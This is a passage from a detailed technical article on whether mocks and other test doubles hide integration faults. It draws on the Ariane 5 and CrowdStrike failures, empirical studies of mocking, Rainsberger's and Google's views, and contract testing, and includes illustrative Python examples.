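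The board accepted the four arguments as technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. A system test should show whether the parts work together in the new rocket, and the board saw "a definite risk" in relying on separate qualification or earlier use on Ariane 4. It would have accepted less precise signals to have the units in the test, because engineers could check precision by analysis and computer simulation.

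The board concluded that including the real units in the system simulations "could" have led engineers to detect the failure. It was more definite that they would have exposed the problem by testing the unit alone, with simulated accelerations for an Ariane 5 flight and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran that test, largely because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

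The system testers thus relied on unit tests that had never used the new rocket's flight path. The board considered simulators reasonable when engineers had first made sure that earlier tests fully covered the part the simulator replaced.

After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory from the flight and reproduced the failure. The rocket had flown normally for the first 36 seconds, so a run with the planned trajectory should have produced much the same result. This supports the board's conclusion about the missing test.

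The board recommended testing with as much real equipment as technically feasible. Furniss, who covered the inquiry for the aviation press, reported that carrying out all 14 of the board's recommendations could cost up to $320 million and would delay the next flight well into 1997. The recommendations included a reappraisal of the rocket's software, so that figure overstates the cost of leaving the inertial units out of the tests.

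### A stand-in nobody meant to use

Accounts of stand-ins in ordinary software tend to come from programmers rather than inquiry boards. In *A story about mocks* (2013), Avery Pennarun, writing as apenwarr, describes a bug in a program he had helped write. The program communicated over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. A server can respond with a *redirect*, which sends the client to a different address. After a redirect, the program should have sent a POST request, which submits data, but it sent a GET request, which normally only fetches data.

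The tests couldn't have caught this because they connected the client to the server through a mock library that left out HTTP, so the client never had a redirect to follow. Pennarun replaced the mock with real HTTP client and server classes, and the tests passed. He then added a test for redirects, which also passed, although he hadn't fixed the bug yet.

This happened because the program used an HTTP library called libcurl in production but not in the tests. Its main function selected libcurl when the program started. The tests used the class directly, without that setting, so they ran a different HTTP client, which handled the redirect correctly. That client was standing in for libcurl, but nobody had written it as a test double, so a developer who searched the tests for mocks would not have found the problem.

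When Pennarun switched the tests to libcurl, he expected the redirect test to fail because the program would make the wrong kind of request, but the program froze instead. He traced the freeze to a timing bug in libcurl. An operating system gives each open connection a number and can reuse the number once the connection closes. Libcurl closed a connection and only later cancelled its request for notifications about that number. If the program had meanwhile opened a new connection with the same number, the late cancellation could apply to the new connection and leave the program waiting indefinitely. A newer version of libcurl fixed the bug.

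Pennarun suspected that the same bug had caused occasional freezes on a small number of devices in the field, but he doesn't describe a check that confirmed it. He concludes that overusing mocks is a lazy way to avoid finding bugs, but his story is less one-sided. Replacing the mock with real HTTP classes revealed nothing until he also used the right library. The fix, which began as one line, took a whole day. The new version of libcurl then broke the program's encrypted connections without his noticing, so his improved tests evidently still had gaps. He also accepts mocks where there is a good reason, such as a library that depends on an outside network.

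A company's own postmortem of an outage caused by a wrong mocked response would be stronger evidence for payment services and similar dependencies, but such accounts are hard to find. Most outages at most technology companies don't lead to a public postmortem, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *Interesting Learnings from Outages*.

Starliner and Ariane show that a stand-in can hide a dangerous fault from capable engineers who test a great deal. No collection of such cases can show how often this happens, because inquiries don't cover emulators that worked, and a fault that a double hides may go unnoticed for years or cause a failure that nobody investigates. Estimating the frequency requires counting many tests, including those that caused no trouble. Researchers have approached the question by comparing large numbers of software projects.

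### CrowdStrike's wildcard

Tests can miss integration faults for reasons other than doubles. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers and, according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), caused a widespread outage. The company had tested the software involved, but a lenient test input had hidden the fault.

CrowdStrike's *sensor* is a program that runs on customers' computers and compares activity there with patterns the company sends out. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes 12 automated test cases with hand-picked patterns, all of which had a *wildcard* in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't need to read the missing value.

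The first patterns of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard in the 21st field, and they worked. One of the patterns in the July update had a specific criterion there instead, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

Before the update's release, an automated checker had compared the new patterns with the written definition of their type, which listed 21 fields, and approved the update. This failure is closer to the Starliner and Ariane cases, because the checker relied on a description of the sensor that didn't match the code. CrowdStrike had also stress-tested the pattern type in its test environment, but again with a pattern that matched any value. It later changed its procedures so that every new pattern would be tested.

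In CrowdStrike's 12 test cases, though, a more faithful component would have made no difference, because the faulty code was already there. Exposing the fault required different input. CrowdStrike has since added tests with a specific criterion in each field, for every type of pattern. Ariane's engineers had left a similar gap when they tested the real inertial units rigorously in isolation, but never with an Ariane 5 flight path.

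## How common is mocking, and do mocked tests miss more faults?

Researchers have studied samples of up to 5,000 projects to count how often programmers use mocks and what they mock. Counting the faults those mocks hide is much harder, and nobody seems to have published a direct rate.

In most of these studies, a "mock" is any object that a test creates with a mocking framework, whether or not the test checks how the object is called. The counts therefore include many stubs but leave out fakes and other doubles that programmers write by hand.

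### How much programmers mock

*An Empirical Study on the Usage of Mocking Frameworks in Software Testing* (Mostafa and Wang, 2014) searched 5,000 open-source projects on GitHub for four Java mocking frameworks. *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Mocking Frameworks in Apache Software* (Xiao, Li and colleagues) did a similar count for 193 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. *To Mock or Not To Mock* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2017) examined only four Java systems, but more closely. Three were open-source and one was commercial, and all were chosen because their developers routinely used mocks.

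| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with mocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mostafa and Wang | GitHub projects that have tests | About 23% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Apache projects | About two thirds |
| Xiao and colleagues | Test files in the Apache projects that use a framework | About 10% on average |
| Spadini and colleagues | Test classes in four systems | 25% |
| Spadini and colleagues | Dependencies of those test classes | 7% |

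A project counts as using mocks if even one of its tests does, so the figures for projects are much higher than those for files or dependencies. Later papers sometimes confuse these measures. For example, *Exploring Challenges in Test Mocking* (Ahmed, Opu and colleagues, 2025) cites Mostafa and Wang's result as 23% of test code, but it is 23% of the projects that have tests.

Project size may partly explain the gap between GitHub and Apache. The Apache projects average 165,000 lines of code, compared with 25,000 for the GitHub projects, and in both samples the projects with mocks tended to be larger.

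The 7% figure for dependencies understates how common mocking is, because it counts the class under test and everyday tools such as lists, which programmers have little reason to replace. Averages also obscure the files that use many mocks. Among the Apache test files that use mocks, 59% create three mock objects or fewer, but 13% create ten or more. Over-mocking is most likely in that 13%, though a count can't confirm it, because a test with ten accurate mocks may be more informative than a test with one inaccurate mock.

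### What they replace

Spadini and colleagues sorted 2,178 dependencies by hand according to their role in the program. In this sample, developers mocked 68–72% of the databases, web services and other external dependencies. They mocked 36% of the "domain objects", which hold the program's business rules, and almost none of Java's own libraries.

These percentages are too high for the four systems as a whole because the researchers sampled mocked and unmocked dependencies separately. Mocks make up 39% of the sample but only 7% of the full set. The ranking is more reliable and agrees with the team's survey of 105 developers. About 82% of them said they always or almost always mock web services, and about 71% said the same of databases. The researchers recruited respondents through Twitter, personal contacts and mailing lists, so people interested in testing may be overrepresented.

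Programmers therefore use mocks mostly where a program interacts with something outside it, which is also where they are most likely to be wrong about how a dependency behaves.

The developers' reasons are harder to establish, because what they said doesn't always match their code. Nearly half of the survey's respondents said they always or almost always mock classes that are closely tied to many others (highly coupled). But when the researchers measured coupling in the four systems, the mocked classes were slightly less coupled on average than the rest, by a negligible margin. Speed also mattered less than the usual argument for mocks suggests. About half of the respondents said slowness is never or almost never their reason for mocking a class, though one interviewee complained that his project's database tests took 40 minutes.

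All three developers the team interviewed said they use the real dependency when they want to test the integration. With a mock, one explained, "we wouldn't know if it actually works". The code partly supports this. Of 938 classes that the developers had mocked at least once, they had also used 650 without a mock in other tests.

That doesn't mean the same connections ran for real. Sonarqube, one of the four systems, has a class called `IssueChangeDao` that reads and writes records in a database. Four sets of tests use it:

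- One tests `IssueChangeDao` itself, with a real database.
- One tests a web service together with a real database.
- Two test other classes that call `IssueChangeDao`, and both replace it with a mock.

If one of those two callers relies on a wrong assumption about `IssueChangeDao`, its own tests can still pass, and so can the tests of `IssueChangeDao`. The web service test might reveal the mistake, but only if it runs that caller in a way that triggers it. Counting the classes that run unmocked somewhere in the test suite doesn't measure how many pairs of classes run together.

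### Where developers have trouble

Keeping a mock's behaviour compatible with the original was a major problem for the developers in Spadini and colleagues' study, especially when the original changed often. One respondent wrote that "you are always guessing that what you mock will work" the same way with the real objects. An interviewee said he couldn't remember ever finding a bug by using mocks. These remarks show that developers know about the risk, but one interviewee's memory is weak evidence of how many bugs mocks find.

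Spadini's team later studied how mocks change over time. According to TU Delft's *Automated Software Testing*, a course that draws on both studies, internal changes to a class often forced developers to change tests that used mocks. *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (Tiwari, Monperrus and Baudry, 2022) cites the team's finding that developers are most likely to introduce mocks when they first write a test class. Many mocks are therefore about as old as the tests they belong to and have had that long to diverge from the code they replace.

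Counting edits to mocks measures the maintenance work they cause, but it misses mocks that no longer match the real dependency, because developers have little reason to edit a mock while its test still passes.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 25,302 questions about mocking from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, posted between August 2008 and August 2024. They used software to group the questions into 30 topics by the words they contained. They also had an AI model sort the questions by type and then checked its labels by hand. More than 70% asked how to do something. Questions that asked why something happened were more common in discussions of errors.

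Questions about choosing a framework were popular and tended to get answers quickly. Questions about HTTP requests and responses, which have become more common since 2018, took longer to resolve and more often went unanswered. Most programs use HTTP to reach outside services, so developers are struggling with the most common use of mocks.

But people post on Stack Overflow when they are stuck, for example because a mock won't compile. A programmer whose mock wrongly accepts dollars has a passing test and no reason to post. The study therefore shows which doubles are hard to build, but not which ones are wrong. An easy double may be wrong more often than a hard one if its author never had to read the documentation.

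### Why planted faults can't measure a wrong double

Researchers often judge a set of tests by *mutation analysis*. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, and reruns the tests. If a test fails, it has caught the planted fault. The tool repeats this with many different changes, and the *mutation score* is the share that the tests caught.

This looks like a good way to compare tests that use mocks with tests that don't. The trouble is that the tool normally plants its faults in the code that calls the dependency, while the mistake in question is in the double. The shop's earlier bug, in which it sends dollars to a company that expects cents, shows what goes wrong:

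```python
self.payments.charge(card, order.total // 100)
```

The author of the test shares the mistake, so the mock expects 20 for an order of $20.00:

```python
def test_twenty_dollar_order():
    payments = PaymentsMock("4242", 20)
    order = Order(total=2000)
    Shop(payments).checkout(order, "4242")
    assert order.status == "paid"
    payments.verify()
```

Now suppose a mutation tool makes five changes to `checkout`, one at a time:

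| Planted change | What the test does |
|---|---|
| `order.total == 0` becomes `order.total != 0` | Fails, because the order ends up "empty" |
| The call to `charge` disappears | Fails, because `verify` finds no call |
| `"paid"` becomes `""` | Fails, because the status is wrong |
| `// 100` becomes `* 100` | Fails, because the mock receives 200,000 |
| `// 100` becomes `// 1` | Fails, because the mock receives 2000 |

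The test catches all five changes, for a mutation score of 100%, but the shop still charges 20 cents for a $20 order. The last row is worse than a missed fault, because dividing by 1 leaves the amount in cents, which fixes the shop's bug. The test fails on the correct code, and the tool counts that failure as a success.

A mutation score of this kind depends only on the code, the test and the double, so it would be the same whatever unit the real payment company used.

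Planting faults elsewhere doesn't solve the problem. If the tool changes the double, for instance by making it decline a card it used to accept, a failing test shows that the double's responses affect the result, but not whether they match the real company's. If the tool changes the real dependency, a test with a hand-written double can't detect the fault, because the real dependency never runs. The resulting score of zero would be an unfair measure of mocking, since the dependency's own tests might have caught many of the same faults.

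Tiwari and colleagues' experiment illustrates the limits. Their tool, RICK, records the calls between parts of a Java program while it is in use, including the arguments and return values. It then writes tests in which mocks return the recorded values. Some of these tests check a method's return value, and others check the arguments it passes to the mocks, or the number and order of its calls to them.

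The team tried RICK on three programs: a route planner, a tool for drawing graphs and a library for PDF documents. It produced 294 tests for 128 methods. Mutation analysis showed that the tests caught faults in those methods effectively, and that the different kinds of check caught different faults. This is good evidence that mocks can help find mistakes in the code that calls them, contrary to the experience of the interviewee who had never found a bug that way.

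The RICK study provides little evidence about integration with outside services, though. RICK mocks only classes that belong to the program itself, and the researchers planted the faults in the methods under test. The mocks' responses are also recorded from the real objects, so they can't contain the wrong guesses a human author might make, although they can go out of date.

Only 154 of the 294 tests (52%) fully reproduced the situation that RICK had recorded. This figure measures how well the tool rebuilds a running program's state inside a test, not how often programmers' mocks are wrong. Still, it suggests that recording real responses is not always enough to recreate the conditions in which a program received them.

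### Faults between systems

Another approach is to study failures that happened between real systems. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) did this in *Fail through the Cracks* for cloud software, where a single service often depends on many separately developed programs. They also tested Spark, which processes large amounts of data, together with Hive, which lets people store and query data as tables. The two often work on the same data, and the tests found 15 new discrepancies in how they handled it.

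The 15 mismatches are notable because both projects are mature and widely used. But the count doesn't measure what share of tests would have failed, and a mismatch may never cause trouble for a user. Nor is it evidence that mocks hid anything, since a mismatch could have survived because nobody wrote a test for that combination, with or without a double.

*Cross-System Interaction Failures* (2024), a conference talk by Xu, one of the researchers, and his colleague Sun, describes how such a failure can arise. Spark reads a compressed file and receives −1 as its size. Spark's code checks the size with an *assertion*, which stops the program if a condition is false.

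A programmer testing Spark's side of this might write a stub:

```python
class FileStub:
    def size(self):
        return 1024
```

The stub is reasonable, since most files have a positive size, and a test that uses it would pass. The other program's developers could also have a passing test, if they had deliberately chosen −1 to mean that the size isn't available. Each program would then do what its developers intended, and the fault would lie in the combination, so searching either program for a faulty line might turn up nothing. Mutation analysis has the same limitation, because it inserts faults into code that is assumed to be correct.

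Xu and Sun point out that few formal descriptions exist of how cloud systems should behave towards each other. Operating systems have POSIX, a standard that defines how basic operations such as reading a file should behave, but cloud systems have nothing comparable, so anyone writing a test double has to rely on documentation, examples and guesswork. They also argue, in the abstract of their talk, that as developers divide cloud software into smaller and simpler parts, the interactions between the parts become more complex and varied. If they are right, testing each part alone will cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong.

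### The comparison nobody has published

The most direct experiment would run the same tests twice, first with the doubles and then with the real dependencies. The rate of interest is

$$
\frac{\text{tests that pass with the double but fail with the real dependency}}{\text{tests that pass with the double}}
$$

Suppose 1,000 tests pass with doubles and 30 of them fail with the real services. The failure rate would be 3%, but somebody would still have to investigate the 30 failures. Some might have happened because a server was overloaded. Twenty might come from the same wrong assumption about units, in which case the experiment would have found far fewer than 30 mistakes. Starliner's separation sequence is a single documented case of such a pair of runs, one with a double and one without.

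No study described here reports how often mocked tests miss integration faults. The claim that they miss more than tests without mocks is inferred from how doubles work and from individual failures. It is also unknown how often programs contain faults that a double hides, and how many of those faults reach users.

Comparing the bug records of projects that mock a lot with those that mock little wouldn't show whether mocking makes tests miss more faults. Larger projects are more likely to use mocks, and they also have more code in which bugs can occur. Projects that depend on many outside services have more reason to mock and more integrations that can fail, so their reliance on those services could explain any link between heavy mocking and integration failures.

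Evidence in favour of mocks has a similar weakness. Spadini and colleagues cite work by Karlesky and others that reported at least a tenfold reduction in flaws in embedded software, which runs inside machines and devices. But Karlesky's team had combined mocks with writing tests before the code and running them automatically after each change, so any of the three practices could have produced the improvement.

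*Coverage*, the share of a program's code that its tests run, is easier to measure than missed faults, but it doesn't show whether the tests catch faults. A line that sends the wrong amount to a mock still counts as covered. The evidence on whether mocking raises coverage is mixed. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study of several programming languages in which extensive mocking didn't necessarily improve coverage, while Spadini and colleagues cite a tool that used mock databases to raise it.

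The comparison also depends on what the programmer would do without the mock. If she would have tested against the real database, she may miss some faults by using the mock. But some of Spadini and colleagues' respondents worked on old systems whose parts were so entangled that mocking was the only way to test them. Without mocks, those developers would have had no tests, so they would have missed both the integration faults and the ordinary mistakes that a mocked test can catch.

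## How much mocking is too much?

Nobody has measured how many integration faults mocked tests miss, so programmers argue about mocking from experience. They also have different goals, since some want tests that resemble production, while others use mocks to decide how to divide a program into objects.

### Classical and mockist testing

Fowler compares the classical and mockist schools in *Mocks Aren't Stubs* by extending his warehouse example so that the order sends an e-mail if there isn't enough stock. Both schools replace the mail service, since tests shouldn't send e-mails to customers. They differ over the warehouse, an ordinary object in the same program. A classical tester would use the real warehouse because it isn't awkward to use, while a mockist would mock it, like any other object with interesting behaviour.

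Mockists usually work from the outside of a program inwards. A mockist building the shop might test `checkout` before any payment code existed. The mock in that test would specify the call `checkout` needs, such as `charge(card, cents)`, and the next test would cover that call. *Mock Roles, not Objects* (Freeman, Mackinnon and colleagues, 2004) presents mocks as a guide to discovering which types a program needs. A role is a job that one object needs done, such as taking payments, whichever class does it. The paper describes mocks as less interesting for isolating tests from third-party libraries than many programmers think.

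The schools also disagree about what should happen when a heavily used object breaks. With classical testing, the tests of every object that uses it may fail too, whereas with mocks usually only its own tests fail. Mockists prefer the narrower failure because it points to the fault. Classical testers reply that the fault is easy to find if they run the tests after every small change, and that the tests of other objects sometimes catch errors that the broken object's own tests missed.

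Fowler prefers the classical style, but he admits that he has tried mockist testing only on toy programs and knows good developers who are happy with it. He insists that teams using either style also need broader tests of the whole system.

### Only mock types you own

The inventors of mock objects first used them to replace databases, web applications and outside libraries. Walnes (2004), in *Mock Objects*, wrote that this "turned out to be a bad approach" and that his group had more success mocking only types it could change. Programmers now know this advice as "only mock types you own", meaning types whose interfaces you can change.

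One reason for the rule is that programmers know less about other people's code than about their own. Needham (2009), in *TDD*, gives the example of Hibernate, a Java library for storing objects in a database. Programmers often mock its `EntityManager` and check that their code made certain calls, but they are only guessing which calls are correct.

The other reason is design. *Mocks are not about isolation but about responsibilities* (2009), an account of a talk by Freeman, reports his view that an interface only lists its methods, while a mock's expectations can also specify when and how to call them. When those expectations become complicated, the programmer can simplify the interface only if she owns it.

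For the shop, following the rule means writing a thin layer, or *adapter*, around the payment company's client:

```python
class CardPayments:
    def __init__(self, client):
        self.client = client

    def take(self, order, card):
        self.client.charge(card, order.total)
```

`checkout` would then call `take(order, card)`, and its tests could mock `CardPayments`. Tests of `CardPayments` would use the real client and the company's test server. The choice between cents and dollars would be in one line of code, and a test could check it by comparing the amount charged with the price. The mock of `CardPayments` can still be wrong, for example if its author forgets that `take` can time out, but the team can read and change the class it imitates.

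The developers in Spadini and colleagues' study seem to have done the opposite, since they mocked databases and web services most. But some of those mocks may have replaced adapters the teams wrote themselves, so the figures don't show how often developers broke the rule.

### Rainsberger's case against integrated tests

J. B. Rainsberger, a consultant who teaches programmers to write tests before code, worries about teams that use too many real components in their tests. He made his case in a blog post now titled *Beware the Integrated Tests Scam*. He defines an *integrated test* as one whose result depends on more than one piece of non-trivial behaviour being correct, which includes most of what other programmers call integration tests.

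Rainsberger starts with a team whose tests all pass although the program has a bug. The team writes an integrated test to catch the bug, and then decides it needs such tests everywhere. He thinks the team can never write enough of them, because each added component multiplies the number of paths through the program.

Suppose a request passes through three components and each can take one of three branches. If the branches are independent, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths, and a fourth component raises the number to 81. Testing each component separately takes only three tests per component. These are *collaboration tests*, which replace a component's neighbours with doubles. Each double then needs *contract tests* to check that the real neighbour gives the same answers. With three answers to check wherever two components meet, the totals are:

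| Components | End-to-end paths | Collaboration tests | Contract tests | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 81 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 30 | 27 | 57 |

Rainsberger assumes a web application that needs 100,000 integrated tests and a team that writes about 2,500 of them, or 2.5%, in a year. He concedes that many of the 100,000 would nearly duplicate each other, so the most important 2.5% might cover anywhere from 10% to 80% of the paths.

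Multiplying branch counts often overstates the number of paths, because branches in real programs depend on each other. The shop's `checkout` can find an empty order, a successful payment or a declined card. If the payment client can accept a charge, decline it or time out, multiplying gives nine paths. Only four exist, because an empty order never reaches the client and each of the client's three outcomes leads to one result in the shop.

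A team can also learn something useful without testing every path. In the three-component example, nine well-chosen end-to-end tests can cover every pair of branches from any two components. Rainsberger accepts that choosing tests by pairs helps but says it still falls short of thorough testing.

The total for the small tests holds only if a component's behaviour depends solely on its neighbour's latest answer. Some faults, such as the shop's double charge after a lost reply, depend on a sequence of events, and collaboration and contract tests will catch these only if somebody thinks of the sequence. In the discussion *Integrated Tests Are A Scam*, a reader who had drawn the branching paths as a tree doubted that the method reduced the number of tests by much.

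Rainsberger's second argument is that relying on integrated tests leads to worse design. Small tests are hard to write for tangled code, so writing them pushes programmers to untangle it. Integrated tests apply less of that pressure, so the code becomes more tangled, small tests become harder to write and the team relies even more on integrated ones. In *Clearing Up the Integrated Tests Scam* he says he has seen this happen, but he gives no data.

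Dan Fabulich, a reader, objected that very few people want to test every path with integrated tests alone. Rainsberger answers in *Some Hidden Costs of Integrated Tests* that he never claimed otherwise. He was complaining about teams that wrote thorough small tests and then duplicated much of that work.

Rainsberger's position is also narrower than his slogan. He doesn't object to end-to-end tests that show customers a feature works, and he writes a few integrated tests where his code meets someone else's. When he announced a later keynote subtitled "A Retrospective And An Apology", he wrote that integrated tests "aren't always a scam". On the podcast Dead Code, he described the problem as one of degree and asked at what point a team is "overpaying for a guarantee".

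### Do programmers write the contract tests?

Rainsberger compares his method to double-entry bookkeeping. Whenever a programmer stubs an answer, she must also test that the real component can give it. Whenever she expects a call, she must test what the real component does when it receives that call.

Rainsberger demonstrates this in *Surely the Mars Rover Needed Integrated Tests*, a reply to a reader's story about a Mars lander whose release system mistook the jerk of the opening parachute for a landing and let the parachute go. He writes a simplified program for the lander and tests one part at a time. Opening the parachute slows the lander, which makes the accelerometer report a sudden change, which makes the release system detach the parachute. But the parachute's own tests show that trying to detach it before landing fails. He finds this conflict without running the parts together, and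 fixes it by making the release system check the altitude.

Rainsberger knew about the fault before he started, which helped. His corrected program still releases the parachute after a jerk at any height below five metres, although the parachute's tests require the lander to have landed. A jerk at three metres would therefore still cause the failure. He had simplified the example on purpose, but his method is meant to catch this kind of mismatch.

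In the same post, Rainsberger writes that most programmers write good collaboration tests but forget the contract tests, and he repeats the complaint in *Abstract Test Cases, 20 Years Later*. Even when both kinds exist, someone can change a stub without noticing that it now contradicts a contract test. Tools can compare the names and types that the two sides use, but in *Who Tests the Contract Tests?* Rainsberger says that as of 2020 he knew of none that could compare their behaviour, so he does it by hand. He concedes that not every programmer will be that disciplined.

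These are a consultant's impressions, and he doesn't say how many teams they are based on. They deserve some weight because they count against his own proposal. A team with ten components that skips the contract tests has 30 tests instead of 57, and no evidence that its doubles behave like the real components.

### Google's experience

Google used mocking heavily for years and then moved away from it, according to Trenk and Bly's chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* (Winters, Manshreck and Wright, 2020). Mocking frameworks at first seemed to suit every problem, because engineers could test a piece of code without working out how to construct its dependencies. Several years later, engineers realised that the tests had needed "constant effort to maintain while rarely finding bugs". Many engineers there now avoid mocking frameworks and write more realistic tests.

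Trenk and Bly prefer the real implementation if it is fast, gives repeatable results and has simple dependencies. An object that holds a date or an amount of money should always be real. Their second choice is a fake, preferably one that the owners of the real component write and maintain. Stubs and checks on calls come last. A stub is useful when a test needs a particular response, such as an error, that the real component or the fake can't produce on demand. When a test has to check calls, they would mostly limit it to calls that change something, such as one that sends an e-mail.

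This is one company's account, and Trenk and Bly don't report how many hours the mocked tests took to maintain, how many bugs they found, or how they compared with other tests. They also explain that mockist testing requires strict design rules, while most engineers at Google wrote code that suited the classical style. Google's bad experience may therefore be better evidence about adding mocks to code designed for classical testing than about mockist testing as Freeman and his colleagues practised it.

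The preferred order also suits a large company. Google can spread slow tests across many servers, and a fake that one team maintains may serve hundreds of engineers. A small shop would probably have to write its own fake of the payment company, and no one else would use it.

### Brittle tests and false passes

Complaints about over-mocking often combine two problems. Some tests are *brittle* and fail after a harmless change to the code, while others give a false pass when the integration is broken. In *On Mocks and Mockist Testing*, Golick (2010) says complaints of "over-mocking" usually come from the second problem, when an object's interface changes but the tests that mock it still pass. *Styles of unit testing*, an article on the Enterprise Craftsmanship site, criticises mocks for the first problem, which it calls "false positives", meaning false alarms.

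A single test can have both. This one uses a bare Python mock in the original shop, without the adapter:

```python
def test_charge():
    payments = Mock()
    Shop(payments).checkout(Order(total=1999), "4242")
    payments.charge.assert_called_once_with("4242", 1999)
```

Suppose a programmer rewrites the call in `checkout` to name its arguments, as in `charge(card=card, amount=order.total)`. The payment company would receive the same request, but the test would fail because the mock treats the two forms as different calls. Yet the same test would pass with the original call even if the company expected dollars instead of cents.

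The two problems need different remedies. A mock with autospec treats both forms as the same call, which makes the test less brittle, but it still accepts the wrong unit. Comparing the price with the amount charged on the company's test server exposes the wrong unit, but leaves `test_charge` as brittle as before. Some remedies for brittleness make false passes more likely. If the programmer replaced 1999 in the assertion with Python's `ANY`, which matches every value, the test would no longer catch any wrong amount.

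Brittle tests create a lot of work in a large company. In the same book's chapter on unit testing, engineers at Google explain that one large change to the code can trigger hundreds of thousands of tests. If a change triggered 200,000 tests and only 0.1% failed for no good reason, somebody would have 200 false alarms to deal with, whereas a false pass causes no trouble until the program uses the real dependency.

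Separating brittleness from false passes also helps to explain two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. According to *Pragmatic integration testing*, also from Enterprise Craftsmanship, programmers should check calls only to outside systems that their application doesn't control. Freeman and his colleagues advise against mocking what you don't own. The first rule reduces brittleness, because programmers can rearrange calls between their own classes at any time but must keep their messages to outside systems in the agreed form. The second reduces false passes, because programmers guess most about how those outside systems behave. An adapter partly satisfies both rules, because the shop's tests check calls only at the edge of the program and the adapter's tests use the real service.

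### Choosing for each dependency

Counting mocks won't tell a team whether it has too many. It can decide for each dependency by asking who can change it, whether it is fast and repeatable, and whether a test can trigger its errors. For the shop, the answers might look like this:

| Dependency | Can the shop's team change it? | Fast and repeatable? | Can a test trigger its errors? | Reasonable choice |
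|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Order` | Yes | Yes | Yes | The real class |
| System clock | No | Fast, but different on every run | Not on demand | A stub with a fixed time |
| Shop's database | The tables, but not the database software | Often, on the developer's own machine | Some, but an outage is awkward | The real database for code that reads and writes to it, a fake elsewhere and a stub for outages |
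| Payment company | No | No | Some, but a lost reply takes extra work | The shop's own adapter, with a fake of it in most tests, a stub for lost replies and the test server for the adapter |

Speed is easy to misjudge. For borderline cases, Trenk and Bly suggest starting with the real implementation and replacing it only if the tests become too slow. Rainsberger also recommends running a local copy of the database, though he thinks only the code that talks directly to the database should need one. Even a fast dependency may need a stub to simulate errors that a test can't trigger in the real one.

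Whatever it chooses, the team should also check whether any test runs the real dependency. Google prefers fakes, but its *Larger Testing* still describes tests with several real dependencies as a significant part of how the company reduces risk. Testing the dependency alone isn't enough, because the mistake may be in the code that calls it, as with Sonarqube's `IssueChangeDao`. A team can list each caller and dependency that run together in production and mark the pairs that also run together in at least one test. If no test runs the shop's code with the payment company's real service, even a single mock of that service is too much.

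## How can a double be kept faithful to the real service?

A shop that tests mostly with a fake needs to check it against the real payment service, but running every test there would lose the speed that made the fake worth writing. Programmers have several faster ways to check the fake, each of which catches some kinds of mistaken assumptions about the service and misses others.

### One set of tests for the fake and the real service

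The shop could write its contract tests once and run them against both the fake and the real service. This example uses pytest, a popular testing tool for Python:

```python
import pytest

class PaymentsContract:
    good_card, empty_card = "4242", "0002"

    def test_counts_in_cents(self):
        self.payments.charge(self.good_card, 1999)
        assert self.last_payment() == "$19.99"

    def test_declines_an_empty_card(self):
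        with pytest.raises(CardDeclined):
            self.payments.charge(self.empty_card, 1999)

    def test_rejects_a_negative_amount(self):
        with pytest.raises(ValueError):
            self.payments.charge(self.good_card, -500)

class TestFake(PaymentsContract):
    def setup_method(self):
        self.payments = FakePayments({"4242": 5000, "0002": 0})

    def last_payment(self):
        cents = 5000 - self.payments.balances["4242"]
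        return f"${cents / 100:.2f}"

class TestRealService(PaymentsContract):
    def setup_method(self):
        self.payments = PaymentsClient()    # connected to the test server

    def last_payment(self):
        return read_payment_page()          # for example "$19.99"
```

Pytest runs the three tests once for each of the last two classes. If the real client raises a `ValueError` for a negative amount, the third test passes with the real service but fails with the fake, which adds 500 cents to the customer's balance instead. The programmer then knows to fix the fake.

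The first test can also catch confusion between dollars and cents, because the provider's payment page shows the unit. If `read_payment_page` returned a bare number, a test whose author assumed amounts were in dollars would pass against both the double and the real service.

Contract tests miss any behavior their author didn't think to check. None of the three tests covers a lost reply, so the fake could still be wrong about that. Contract tests also detect drift only when someone reruns them, and the test server may differ from the live service. The tests take work to write, and running them against the test server is slow. Trenk and Bly consider the slow runs tolerable because only the people who maintain the fake need to do them.

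Trenk and Bly think the team that owns the real service should write the fake, because that team knows how the service behaves and when it changes. If the team won't write one, the service's users can put all their calls to it in one class and write a fake of that class, as the shop did with its adapter. Some teams at Google have given such fakes to the service's owners for others to use. For a service with client libraries in several languages, Trenk and Bly suggest a single fake server that all the libraries can connect to.

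### Contracts written by the caller

If the payment company changes its service, the shop's contract tests won't detect the change until their next run, and by then the checkout may have failed for real customers. With *consumer-driven contracts*, the provider runs the check. The calling team lists the requests it makes and the answers it relies on. Its own tests use the list as a stub, while the provider's tests send the same requests to the real service and compare its answers with the list. Google names Pact and Spring Cloud Contracts as public tools for this.

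In simplified form, one entry from the shop might look like this:

```json
{
  "request":  {"action": "charge", "card": "4242", "amount": 20},
  "response": {"status": "paid"}
}
```

If the payment company renamed `amount` or stopped returning `status`, its own tests would fail before it released the change. The method is therefore good at catching wrong names, wrong formats and drift, but it can miss a disagreement about what a value means. This entry was meant for a $20 order, but the service reads the amount as 20 cents. The provider's tests would still pass, because 20 cents is a valid charge and the service would report it as paid.

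The provider has to cooperate, and for some entries it has to prepare data first, such as a card with no money on it. Two teams in one company can arrange that, but a small shop is unlikely to persuade a payment company to run the shop's tests. Google doesn't use these tools internally, which it attributes to its heavy use of protocol buffers, a system for defining the messages that programs exchange.

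### Recording real traffic

A double can replay recorded answers from the real service instead of relying on its author's guesses. In the most popular version of this at Google, a large test calls the real services and runs continuously on submitted code. If the test passes, a tool saves the traffic. While working and before submitting new code, engineers run a smaller test that replays the saved answers.

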